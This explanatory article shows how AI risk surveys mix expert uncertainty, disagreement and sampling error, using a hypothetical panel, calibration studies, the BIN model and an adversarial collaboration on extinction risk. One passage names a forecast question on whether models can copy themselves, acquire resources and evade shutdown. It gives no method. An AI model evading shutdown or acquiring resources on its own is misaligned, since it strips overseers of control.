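# Expert uncertainty and expert disagreement in AI risk reports

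## Two reasons an AI risk range can be wide

A report on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) may give a wide range because of expert uncertainty, expert disagreement or both. An expert is uncertain when she spreads her belief over many possible values. Experts disagree when their central estimates are far apart. Readers cannot tell the cause from the range alone.

In a hypothetical example, a research team asks two panels of five experts each for the yearly rate of a severe AI incident, which the team has defined beforehand by a death toll or a sum of damage. The experts weigh five candidate values: 0.004%, 0.02%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 2.5%. Each value is five times the one before it. The lowest is one incident in 25,000 years, and the highest is one in 40 years.

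The experts in Panel A are all equally uncertain, and each gives all five values a probability of one-fifth. The experts in Panel B are each certain of a different value.

| Share of belief on each yearly rate | 0.004% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A, every expert | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Panel B, expert 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Panel B, expert 2 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
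| Panel B, expert 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Panel B, expert 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Panel B, expert 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Average of Panel A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average of Panel B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The two panels have the same lowest value, highest value and average distribution. Statisticians call this average the pooled distribution, or linear pool. For each value, it is the sum of the belief that the five experts place on that value, divided by five, which comes to one-fifth for every value in both panels. The mean of that distribution is (0.004 + 0.02 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 2.5) / 5, or about 0.625% a year. The panels differ only in the experts' individual answers, so a reader who sees only "0.004% to 2.5%" cannot tell them apart. Adding the mean or a chart of the whole average distribution would not help, because the distribution and every number computed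 from it are the same for both panels.

The top value, 2.5%, supplies four-fifths of that mean. In Panel A, this contribution comes from a modest suspicion that all five experts share. In Panel B, it comes from one expert, whom the other four think is flatly wrong, and someone who has to act on the mean may well want to know that.

In real panels, members are each somewhat unsure and also disagree somewhat with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on a monthly survey of 339 experts, attributes roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts to the experts' own uncertainty and roughly half to disagreement between them.

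### The vocabulary of elicitation

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) defines expert elicitation as a set of formal methods for drawing out and combining experts' judgements to produce probabilities and quantify uncertainties. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a typical procedure, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first estimates every quantity alone and writes down their reasons. The experts then discuss the results, spending most of the time on the points where they differ. They may revise their estimates afterwards, but they don't have to agree.

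Experts can report their views in several forms. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability. A point estimate is a single number without a range. If the research team collected only point estimates from Panel A, it would presumably receive the middle value, 0.1%, five times and could mistake shared ignorance for firm agreement.

An expert whose 90% quantile for a rate is 0.5% thinks there is a 90% chance that the true rate is 0.5% or lower. Two quantiles form a credible interval, a range that the expert believes contains the true value with a stated probability. For every expert in Panel A, 0.02% to 0.5% is a 60% credible interval because it contains three of the five equally likely values. In Panel B, each expert's interval is a single point.

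*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) presents an older survey that asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of high-level machine intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most human jobs. In one of the four groups, the median answers were 2023, 2048 and 2080. The 57 years between the first and the last give a rough idea of how unsure a typical respondent was. Disagreement is how much respondents' answers to the same question differ, and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of the 50% year was 166 years. That figure may exaggerate the disagreement, because the answer scale ran from 2012 to 5000 and a few very late answers can greatly inflate a standard deviation.

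An analysis can also compare the width of each expert's range with that expert's distance from the others. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) tests whether experts who are far from the group consensus also report wider ranges. The reasoning is that an expert who thinks she knows the answer should be near the consensus and have a narrow range. Some experts seem to adjust their ranges in this way, while others may be over- or underconfident. The outermost members of Panel B fail this test in an extreme way, because they are far from everyone else and have no range at all.

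An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the running example, whose top value is 625 times its bottom one, spans not quite three orders of magnitude. That range is wide but realistic. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.25 and a group of "skeptics" put it at 0.001, a 250-fold difference. A risk band is a range, with a lower and an upper end, that a report gives instead of a single number. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework for AI that produces such bands and states its assumptions, whereas a nuclear engineer would derive point probabilities from records of past failures.

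### Why AI risk reports depend on judgement

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined them to estimate the probability of the accident. Jackson and colleagues explain that neither approach carries over easily to AI because the catastrophes in question have not happened, near misses are poorly documented, and general-purpose systems can fail in ways that nobody listed in advance.

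In the running example, a short record provides only weak evidence about the true rate. If the rate were 2.5% a year, the chance of ten years without an incident would be 0.975 to the tenth power, about 78%. If it were 0.004%, the chance would be 99.96%. Ten years without an incident would therefore shift the odds between the highest and lowest candidate rates by a factor of less than 1.3, although the rates differ by a factor of 625. The experts in Panel A would learn little, and the expert in Panel B who is certain of 2.5% could keep that estimate.

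Tests of AI systems do not fill the gap either. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) can indicate that a capability exists, but the probability that someone uses it to do great harm depends on attackers, defenders and circumstances outside the test. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists elicitation as the method for estimating probabilities where empirical data are missing. Jackson and colleagues are less comfortable with elicitation because they regard the growing reliance on it as partly compensating for weak evaluations, and because experts too struggle to give informed judgements without some data to calibrate on.

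Organisations that want numbers for AI risk ask people to estimate them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey round in which AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public judged how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. There is no series of past cases from which to calculate that probability. This lack of data can leave one expert unsure, and it can also leave two confident experts free to disagree, which is one reason uncertainty and disagreement so often occur together.

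### A third width: the sampling interval

Many survey reports give a sampling interval, usually labeled a "95% confidence interval". It shows how much the group's median or mean might have differed if other members of the same population had answered. It doesn't measure each expert's own uncertainty or the disagreement among experts, though readers can easily mistake it for the likely range of the risk itself.

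Researchers often compute a confidence interval for the median by bootstrapping. A computer draws answers at random from the survey responses, repeating some and leaving out others, until it has as many as the original survey. It calculates the median of this sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these medians form the interval. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey on AI timelines, shades such a region around its forecast curves, based on 10,000 rounds. The shaded region shows how precisely the survey estimates the group's combined forecast, though a reader could easily mistake it for the experts' uncertainty about the future.

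For Panel B, the method gives a 95% interval for the median of 0.004% to 2.5%, the panel's whole range, because five answers are too few to estimate the median precisely. With fifty experts, ten of them certain of each value, the interval narrows to 0.02% to 0.5%. With five hundred, a hundred certain of each value, it shrinks to the single value 0.1%. Yet the experts are no surer and disagree as much as before, with a hundred still certain of 0.004% and another hundred of 2.5%. In Panel A the interval has no width even with five experts, because all five give the same central estimate, although each is still as uncertain as before.

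A survey of 272 AI experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), contains all three widths. For each risk within their expertise, the experts distributed 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the spread of an expert's points shows that expert's own uncertainty. The experts also disagree. In the paper's words, they "diverge sharply" on how much probability to place on the catastrophic level. The third width is the interval around the experts' mean. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the mean probability of catastrophic harm within five years is 21.5%, with a bootstrapped 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%.

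That last interval is a sampling interval, and it is much narrower than the spread of expert opinion. About 120 experts rated this risk. A sampling interval for a mean narrows with the square root of the number of respondents, so an interval about 9.5 points wide implies a standard deviation of roughly 26 percentage points among their answers. This is a rough estimate, but the order of magnitude should be right. The labels are also confusing, because the main text calls these intervals "confidence" intervals and a supplementary file calls them "credible" intervals, which, in the sense used above, would make them ranges that experts believe contain the true value.

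*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers in a 2023 survey estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Half of the answers were therefore 5% or lower, and the other half must have averaged at least 27% to produce that mean. Surveying another thousand researchers would make the median more precise but would not reduce the disagreement between these halves.

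A sampling interval also doesn't account for who chooses to answer. It is calculated as if respondents were a random sample of some wider population, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. Adding more volunteers of the same kind would narrow the interval without reducing that bias.

A report can show the different widths separately in little space. The tables in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, list the quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers) and the standard deviation next to the bounds of the 95% confidence interval. The quartiles and standard deviation show how far apart the respondents are, while the confidence interval shows how precisely the survey estimates their mean. None of these figures measures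 how uncertain each respondent is, so a survey has to ask about that separately.

### Three kinds of band

A report that turns individual answers into a range has to choose a rule for doing so. Three rules give three kinds of band:

- An envelope band runs from the lowest value that any expert gives to the highest.
- A consensus band is a range that the panel, or most of it, accepts as its joint answer.
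- Per-group bands give a separate range for each camp or profession among the experts.

The "0.004% to 2.5%" of the running example is an envelope band, and it is the same for Panel A and Panel B.

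## What one expert's uncertainty about a probability means

An expert who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at 5% has already expressed her uncertainty about whether one will happen, because 5% is her credence that it will. If she then says "somewhere between 1% and 20%", it isn't obvious what the range adds. A range of 160 to 170 centimetres for someone's height can be checked with a tape measure, but nobody will ever measure the probability of a catastrophe.

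Experts who give such a range may mean quite different things by it:

- The event has an underlying rate or chance, and the expert doesn't know what it is.
- Her evidence doesn't support any single credence, so she holds several and gives none of them more weight than the others.
- She has a single credence but expects new evidence to move it, and the range shows how far.
- The lower end shows how strongly the evidence supports the event, and the upper end shows how much room the evidence leaves for it.

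An expert in Panel A, who gives a one-fifth probability to each of the five yearly rates, would report a different range for each of these meanings.

### A range of possible rates

The running example fits this meaning most easily. A Panel A expert thinks that severe AI incidents occur at some yearly rate, and her 60% credible interval for the rate is 0.02% to 0.5%. Risk analysts distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance. Because of aleatoric uncertainty, she couldn't tell whether next year would bring an incident even if she knew that the rate was 0.5%. Her interval describes only her epistemic uncertainty about the rate.

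Suppose the research team asks her for the probability of an incident next year. If her probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, she has to answer 0.625%, the mean of her distribution. But if the team asks for her best guess of the rate, she may well answer 0.1%, the median, because she thinks the true rate is as likely to be above that value as below it.

Both answers are honest reports of the same beliefs, though one is more than six times the other. Two Panel A experts with the same beliefs would therefore seem to disagree if they understood the question differently. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, advise against asking only for a "best guess" because experts may take it to mean the mode (the most probable value), the median or the mean. The choice would hardly matter if the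 range were narrow and symmetrical, but here the highest rate dominates the mean. This is why the expert's probability for next year can lie outside her own 60% interval for the rate without being a mistake.

This meaning is harder to apply to an event that can happen only once, such as human extinction, because there is no yearly rate to observe. An expert can still divide her probability according to facts she doesn't know. She might think there is a 20% chance that advanced AI systems will prove hard to control, and put the probability of catastrophe at 21% if they do and 1% if they don't. Her overall probability is then 5%, with a range of 1% to 21%. But the width of the range depends on which facts she uses to divide her probability, so the range is informative only if she names those facts. If she kept dividing until each case specified the whole course of events, the probability of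 catastrophe in each case would be either 0% or 100%, and her range would be 0% to 100%.

### Several credences without weights

Some philosophers deny that a rational person must have an exact credence in every claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an alternative that represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, called a credal set. The set is like a committee inside one person's head, in which each member has an exact probability for every claim and all members have an equal vote. The person's range for a claim runs from the lowest probability on the committee to the highest.

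The philosopher James Joyce supports this view by comparing two coins. One is fair and has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses. Nobody has tossed the other, and it may be biased in either direction. A person with exact credences will probably put heads at 50% for both, although she has good evidence about one coin and none about the other. With a credal set, she can represent this difference by assigning 50% to heads for the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 100% for the second.

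Isaac Levi, another defender, distinguishes two reasons why an expert might answer with a range. She may have an exact credence but be unable to identify it, in which case a longer interview might help. Or she may have thought the matter through and concluded that a "numerically determinate judgement would be unwarranted and arbitrary", as Levi puts it in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. In that case, pressing her for a number would produce one she doesn't believe.

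In the example, a Panel A expert gives each rate a weight of one-fifth, so she doesn't hold a credal set of this kind. She might object that she chose equal weights only because she had no reason to prefer any rate. If she withdraws the weights, she can no longer compute the mean, and her answer for next year becomes "0.004% to 2.5%".

The difference would affect how an expert trades a contract that pays $1 million if a severe incident happens next year. An expert with a probability of 0.625% values the contract at $6,250, so she would buy it for less and sell it for more. An expert who considers several probabilities from 0.004% to 2.5% without weighting them, and trades only when all of them support the trade, would buy below $40 and sell above $25,000. At any price in between, she may refuse both to buy and to sell, which an expert with a single probability has no reason to do.

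Her caution can keep her from learning from new evidence. Under the usual rule, each committee member updates separately. But the members of the committee in her head, like those of Panel B, are each certain of one rate, so an incident wouldn't change any of their minds, and the range would stay at 0.004% to 2.5%. Adding members with every possible mixture of weights wouldn't help, because the five certain members would still set the ends of the range. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia.

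The width of a credal range also does not measure how much evidence an expert has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one who says a coin favours heads and one who says it favours tails. Someone who has heard both witnesses has more evidence than someone who has heard neither, but both people may have a wide range.

### Expected movement under new evidence

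The economist John Maynard Keynes observed in 1921 that new evidence can raise or lower a probability, but either way it provides "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He called this the weight of an argument. Peden (2018) prefers that term to the more common "weight of evidence", which lawyers use for the balance between the two sides of a case.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms's notion of resilience is a way to express weight while keeping exact credences. A credence is resilient if new evidence would hardly change it. In the two-coin example, suppose that a person at first considers every possible bias of the untested coin equally likely. If it lands heads once, her probability of heads on the next toss rises from 50% to 67%. If she began with the same assumption about a coin that has since landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, one more head raises that probability only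 to 50.5%.

A Panel A expert's probability would change little after a year without an incident but a lot after a year with one. If next year passes without an incident, her probability for the following year falls from 0.625% to about 0.616%. Ten such years would lower it to 0.54%. A single incident next year would raise it to 2.08%, because she would then assign 80% probability to the highest rate. An expert who was certain that the rate was 0.625% would give the same probability today but would keep it at 0.625% whatever happened.

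An expert who gives a range for how her credence might move has to state which evidence she has in mind, such as another afternoon's thought, a year of incident reports or the true rate. Over the next year, the Panel A expert's credence has a 99.4% chance of drifting down to 0.616% and a 0.6% chance of jumping to 2.08%. The probability-weighted average is her present 0.625%, as it must be, because an expert who expected her credence to rise on average should have raised it already. If she were instead told the true rate, her credence would move to one of the five candidate values, so her range for its movement is the same as her range for the rate.

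An expert who rounds 0.625% to "under 1%" because she feels unsure discards part of her estimate without telling anyone how unsure she is. She could instead report 0.625% and say that she expects another week of work to move her estimate up or down by a factor of two.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn proposes measuring ignorance directly. In his example, an observer has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has one. But the observer knows of a star on only one of the six sides, and as many as four might have one, since only two are known to be blank. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility, and the gap between them comes from the three unseen sides.

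He writes such judgements as a confidence triplet [C, N, I]. For AI risk, C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that none will, and I is ignorance. The three add up to one. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I, which is everything the evidence against a catastrophe doesn't rule out. Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N), which leaves ignorance out. The die has the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], so the formula gives 1/3, as if the hidden sides had stars in the same proportion as the visible ones.

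A Panel A expert's triplet depends on how much ignorance she claims as well as on her probability. If she claims no ignorance, it is [0.00625, 0.99375, 0], and Belief, Plausibility and probability all equal 0.625%. If she thinks she has only a tenth of the information she would need, it becomes [0.000625, 0.099375, 0.9]. Her probability is still 0.625%, but Belief falls to 0.06% and Plausibility rises to 90%. A reader who mistook "0.06% to 90%" for a credible interval would be badly misled. Lohn cautions that Belief and Plausibility are not always bounds on a probability, and he expects that high ignorance about AI may produce alarmingly large Plausibility figures.

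He applies the triplets to the skeptics and the concerned group whose probabilities of existential catastrophe differ 250-fold:

| | C (Belief) | N | I | Probability, C / (C + N) | Plausibility, C + I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

With these triplets, the two groups find the case for catastrophe equally strong. They differ in how strong they find the case against it and in how much they don't know. The skeptics have substantial reasons to expect no catastrophe, while the concerned group has almost no reasons either way.

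Lohn constructed these triplets himself. The study's participants were asked for probabilities but not for their level of ignorance. He says only that equal Belief is mathematically possible, and he thinks, based on the groups' arguments, that their levels of Belief probably differed. The concerned group's 0.25 would also follow from [0.25, 0.75, 0], which contains no ignorance.

The example also depends heavily on the formula. The concerned group's probability of 0.25 is calculated from the 0.2% of its triplet's total that isn't ignorance. For the same triplets, a rule that divided ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe would give the skeptics a probability of about 0.25 and the concerned group one of about 0.50. The 250-fold gap would shrink to a factor of two.

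To obtain real triplets, a survey would have to ask for more than a probability. Lohn recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the event will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He concedes that the answers might be less accurate than probabilities, since analysts have had more practice estimating probabilities.

### The objection that one number is enough

An expert who gives a probability for each possible rate is giving probabilities of probabilities, which philosophers call second-order probabilities. One objection to printing the Panel A expert's interval in a report is that second-order probabilities make no practical difference. The Panel A expert and the expert who is certain of a 0.625% rate give the same probability of an incident next year, so they would accept the same bets on it and pay the same premium to insure against it.

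The main reply is based on resilience, which is how little a probability would change in response to new evidence. After one incident, the Panel A expert's probability would more than triple, while the other expert's would not change. A reader who knows only the 0.625% figure can't predict either reaction, so they can't judge whether more research might change the estimate.

The two experts also differ today about longer periods. The expert who is certain of 0.625% gives a 47% probability of at least one incident in the next hundred years. The Panel A expert has to work out the century's probability separately for each rate and then take the average, which is 29%. Her figure is lower because she thinks the rate may be so low that a century would probably pass without an incident. Using only her median rate of 0.1% would give 9.5%. Her second-order probabilities do reduce to one number for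 each question, but a reader can't derive the number for the century from the number for next year alone.

For an event that can happen only once in a fixed period, that second argument is unavailable, so the reply depends on resilience alone. Many people would rather bet on the coin with a long record than on the untested one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that resilience doesn't make this preference rational under the standard theory, because the probability of winning is 50% for both coins. Resilience does give a reason to look for more evidence before betting, if possible.

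### How well calibrated experts' own intervals are

An expert's interval is useful only if its width is related to how often she is wrong. Researchers can test this with calibration questions, whose answers the researchers already know or will soon learn. If experts give 90% intervals, about 90% of the true values should fall inside them.

Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 such forecasts by 526 experts from 49 studies. The experts answered questions from their own fields and gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. The true values were concentrated near or beyond the ends of the experts' ranges, which is the pattern expected from overconfidence.

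The paper prints the full results for one of these studies, in which 20 experts on ice sheets answered 16 questions each. In 128 of the 320 answers (40%), the true value lay outside the expert's 90% interval, four times the expected 10%. One expert missed once in 16 questions, while another missed 12 times. The experts also tended to miss together. On one question, the true value was at or above the 95th percentile given by 18 of the 20 experts.

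There is some evidence of overconfidence about AI as well. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked readers of his website about 30 questions and requested 90% ranges for half of them. One question was what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. It was too early to grade the answers in February 2025, but *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) showed that many respondents would be wrong, because their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible result would fall inside more than half of them. Anyone could have answered "0 to 100%". Carlini found similar overconfidence across the questions, though his respondents were volunteers, not a panel of experts.

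Carlini's inference relies only on the disagreement among respondents, so it works without knowing the true answer. The same reasoning applies to Panel B. At most one of its five experts can be right, so at least four have understated their uncertainty. When experts give narrow intervals that are far apart, a reader therefore has grounds to widen them, even without a record of past cases.

An expert who is well calibrated about ice sheets may not be well calibrated about AI catastrophes, and it is unclear how anyone would grade an interval around the probability of a one-off event. If the catastrophe happens, we still don't know whether its probability was inside the range. It is easier to check an expert's forecast of how much their own estimate will change. An expert who expects their estimate to change by no more than a factor of two after a week of study can do the study and compare the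 estimates from before and after.

Many surveys on extinction risk ask each respondent for a single probability, so readers can't check the answers in this way. In one survey that Lohn mentions, the median superforecaster put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. He presumes that the forecasters' certainty of extinction was much lower than that, but the survey didn't measure it. A respondent may answer 5% after years of study or after ten seconds, and the published spread of answers would be the same.

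Asking experts only for single numbers may also make the central estimate worse. Cooke and colleagues compared two ways of combining a panel's answers to their calibration questions into one prediction. One method averaged the experts' medians, and the other averaged their full distributions and took the median of the result. Averaging the medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large.

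## Why experts on AI risk give different numbers

Disagreement is a property of a panel, not of any one expert. To measure it, a research team takes one central estimate from each expert, such as the median, and calculates how far apart the estimates are. The five medians in Panel A are all 0.1%, so the panel has no disagreement, even though each expert in it is uncertain. The medians in Panel B run from 0.004% to 2.5%, so the highest is 625 times the lowest. If the team dropped the experts with the highest and lowest medians, that ratio would fall to 25 without anyone changing her mind.

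The definition leaves out how widely each expert spreads her belief. A Panel A expert and the Panel B expert who is certain of 0.1% have the same median, so a panel of just these two would have no disagreement. But their means are 0.625% and 0.1%, so a team that compared means would find disagreement. A report therefore has to state which central estimate it compares.

### Causes of disagreement

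Two experts may disagree because they have different information. The Panel B expert who is certain of 2.5% might have seen confidential incident reports that the others haven't. If she shared those reports, the panel's estimates might converge.

Experts can also interpret the same information differently. Suppose the whole panel knows that ten years have passed without a severe incident. One expert may conclude that safeguards work, while another may think the AI systems of those years were too weak to do much harm, and sharing documents wouldn't reduce their disagreement.

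Experts sometimes disagree because they understand the question differently. With Lohn's partly hidden die, a person might reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident they are that a star will come up, but 4/6 when asked whether one could. Two people with the same beliefs about the die would seem to differ by a factor of four if one heard "will" and the other "could".

The remaining causes are systematic error (bias) and random error (noise). A biased expert might overestimate the chance of change in forecast after forecast. Noise might lead an expert to say 0.02% in the morning and 0.1% in the afternoon on the same evidence, perhaps because she finds it hard to turn a vague hunch into a number.

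Bias causes disagreement only if it differs between experts. If all five members of a panel overestimate the rate by a factor of ten, the ratios between their estimates stay the same. A panel can therefore agree closely and be badly wrong. For example, 18 of 20 ice-sheet experts erred in the same direction on one question.

### How the BIN model separates bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, present a statistical model, the BIN model, that estimates how much each of the three contributes to a group's forecasts. They explain the idea with a game in which a researcher flips a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Someone who knows nothing else should say 25%. Three other forecasters might behave as follows:

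- An informed forecaster learns the result of the first toss. She says 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails.
- A noisy forecaster sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one. He also says 50% or 0%.
- A biased forecaster believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. She says 36% in every round.

The table shows how their forecasts differ statistically over many rounds. The outcome counts as 1 if both tosses are heads and 0 otherwise, and the covariance measures how much the forecasts rise and fall with the outcome.

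| Forecaster | Mean forecast | Variance of forecasts | Covariance with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Noisy | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Biased | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

A forecaster is biased if her mean forecast differs from the true frequency, which is 0.25 here. Her information is measured by the covariance of her forecasts with the outcome, and her noise is the variance of her forecasts minus that covariance. If she sees two tosses and believes both count when only one does, her forecasts have a variance of 0.1875 and a covariance of 0.0625, so her noise is 0.125.

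The full model applies the same reasoning to quantities that nobody observes directly. Z* is the sum of all the signals that bear on an event, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. Z is a forecaster's interpretation of the signals she has seen. The three components are then:

- bias = E[Z] − E[Z*], the difference between the two averages
- information = Cov(Z, Z*)
- noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*)

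The model assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they did, they could correct for both, and neither would affect their forecasts. It also assumes that a group's average bias, information and noise are the same for every question.

A single round of the coin game can't show which forecaster is informed and which is noisy, because both may say 50% and then look equally good. Over hundreds of rounds, two heads come up after half of the informed forecaster's 50% forecasts but only a quarter of the noisy forecaster's. This is why the BIN model needs many questions with known answers. Satopää and colleagues applied it to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The groups they compared had answered between 87 and 191 questions. Training, teamwork and the selection of top forecasters had all improved accuracy,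 in each case mainly by reducing noise.

Researchers can't collect such a record for human extinction, because nobody would be left to record a "yes". As long as every answer is "no", the covariance between forecasts and outcomes is zero for every forecaster, however well informed. A team could estimate a group's bias from short-term AI questions and assume that the same bias affects its extinction forecasts. But Satopää and colleagues used questions that had been open for no more than 180 days, and extending such a result to 2100 would require a large assumption.

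### An attempt to find the causes by debate

Researchers can still ask people who disagree about extinction to work out why they disagree. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents try to state each other's views fairly and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The 250-fold gap that Lohn built his triplets for comes from that collaboration.

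The team recruited 11 "skeptics" (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The other 11 participants were "concerned" AI safety researchers and generalist researchers, whom the team expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The team began its search for the concerned group with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the team chose people whose views were far apart, the study can't show how much AI experts in general disagree.

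Skeptics and concerned participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. For eight weeks they read background material, argued on an online forum and questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with a member of the other group, and the two summarised each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

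| Probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics, before | Skeptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were beginning to react. The debate itself may therefore have narrowed the gap by even less than 5 points.

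Random noise probably didn't cause the gap. If it had, the skeptics' low forecasts from the previous year would probably have drifted upwards when the team asked again. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause either. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other group did, although some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

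Small changes of mind are not unusual in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in them said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said that they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### Spread on a logarithmic scale

The choice of scale determines which of the two groups seems more divided. In percentage points, the concerned group does, because its first forecasts spanned 61 points and the skeptics' spanned 3. On a logarithmic scale, the skeptics seem more divided. Equal distances on that scale stand for equal ratios, so the step from 0.1% to 1% is as long as the step from 1% to 10%. The skeptics' highest forecast was 30 million times their lowest, while the concerned group's highest was about 16 times its lowest.

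An ordinary chart would put all the skeptics in one clump near zero, even though someone who says 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, has a very different picture of the world from someone who says 3%. Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithmic measures in their analysis because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than a change from 15% to 18%.

The logarithmic scale cannot show an answer of exactly zero. It also makes the range depend heavily on one very low answer, which may be careless. One of the skeptics later corrected a typing error in a first forecast. Quartiles are therefore safer to use than the lowest and highest answers.

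A large ratio between two estimates does not always matter for a decision. A fair premium for insuring $1 million is a tenth of a cent if the risk is one in a billion and a dollar if it is one in a million. Risks of 4% and 65% differ only by a factor of about 16, but their premiums differ by $610,000. The logarithmic scale is the right one for measuring how differently people think, but the difference in percentage points is closer to how much a disagreement matters for a decision.

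### The questions behind the gap

The participants and the team proposed about 250 cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a participant's forecast. The team collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and hour-long forecasts on four. Participants gave the probability of each outcome and their probability of catastrophe if it occurred.

The best crux for narrowing the gap concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For a skeptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael, the answers were:

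| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If METR doesn't find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A positive finding would push this pair further apart. The expected gap shrinks only because both think a negative finding is more likely. The team combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance of a positive finding, which gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than today. By the team's logarithmic measure, answering the question would remove about 5% of the pair's disagreement on average.

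A forecaster who gives a very low probability must also think it unlikely that resolving any crux will raise it much. A skeptic at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of evidence that would raise her forecast to 1%, because a 10% chance of moving to 1% already accounts for her whole 0.1%.

Participants disagreed about what the same event would mean for AI risk, even within their own groups. One such event was world economic growth above 15% in any year before 2070, to which the concerned group gave a median probability of 43% and the skeptics 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that people had powerful AI under control, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

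The groups also trusted different people. One question was about five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If at least three of them halved their own risk estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%, while the median skeptic wouldn't change theirs. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 5% or more.

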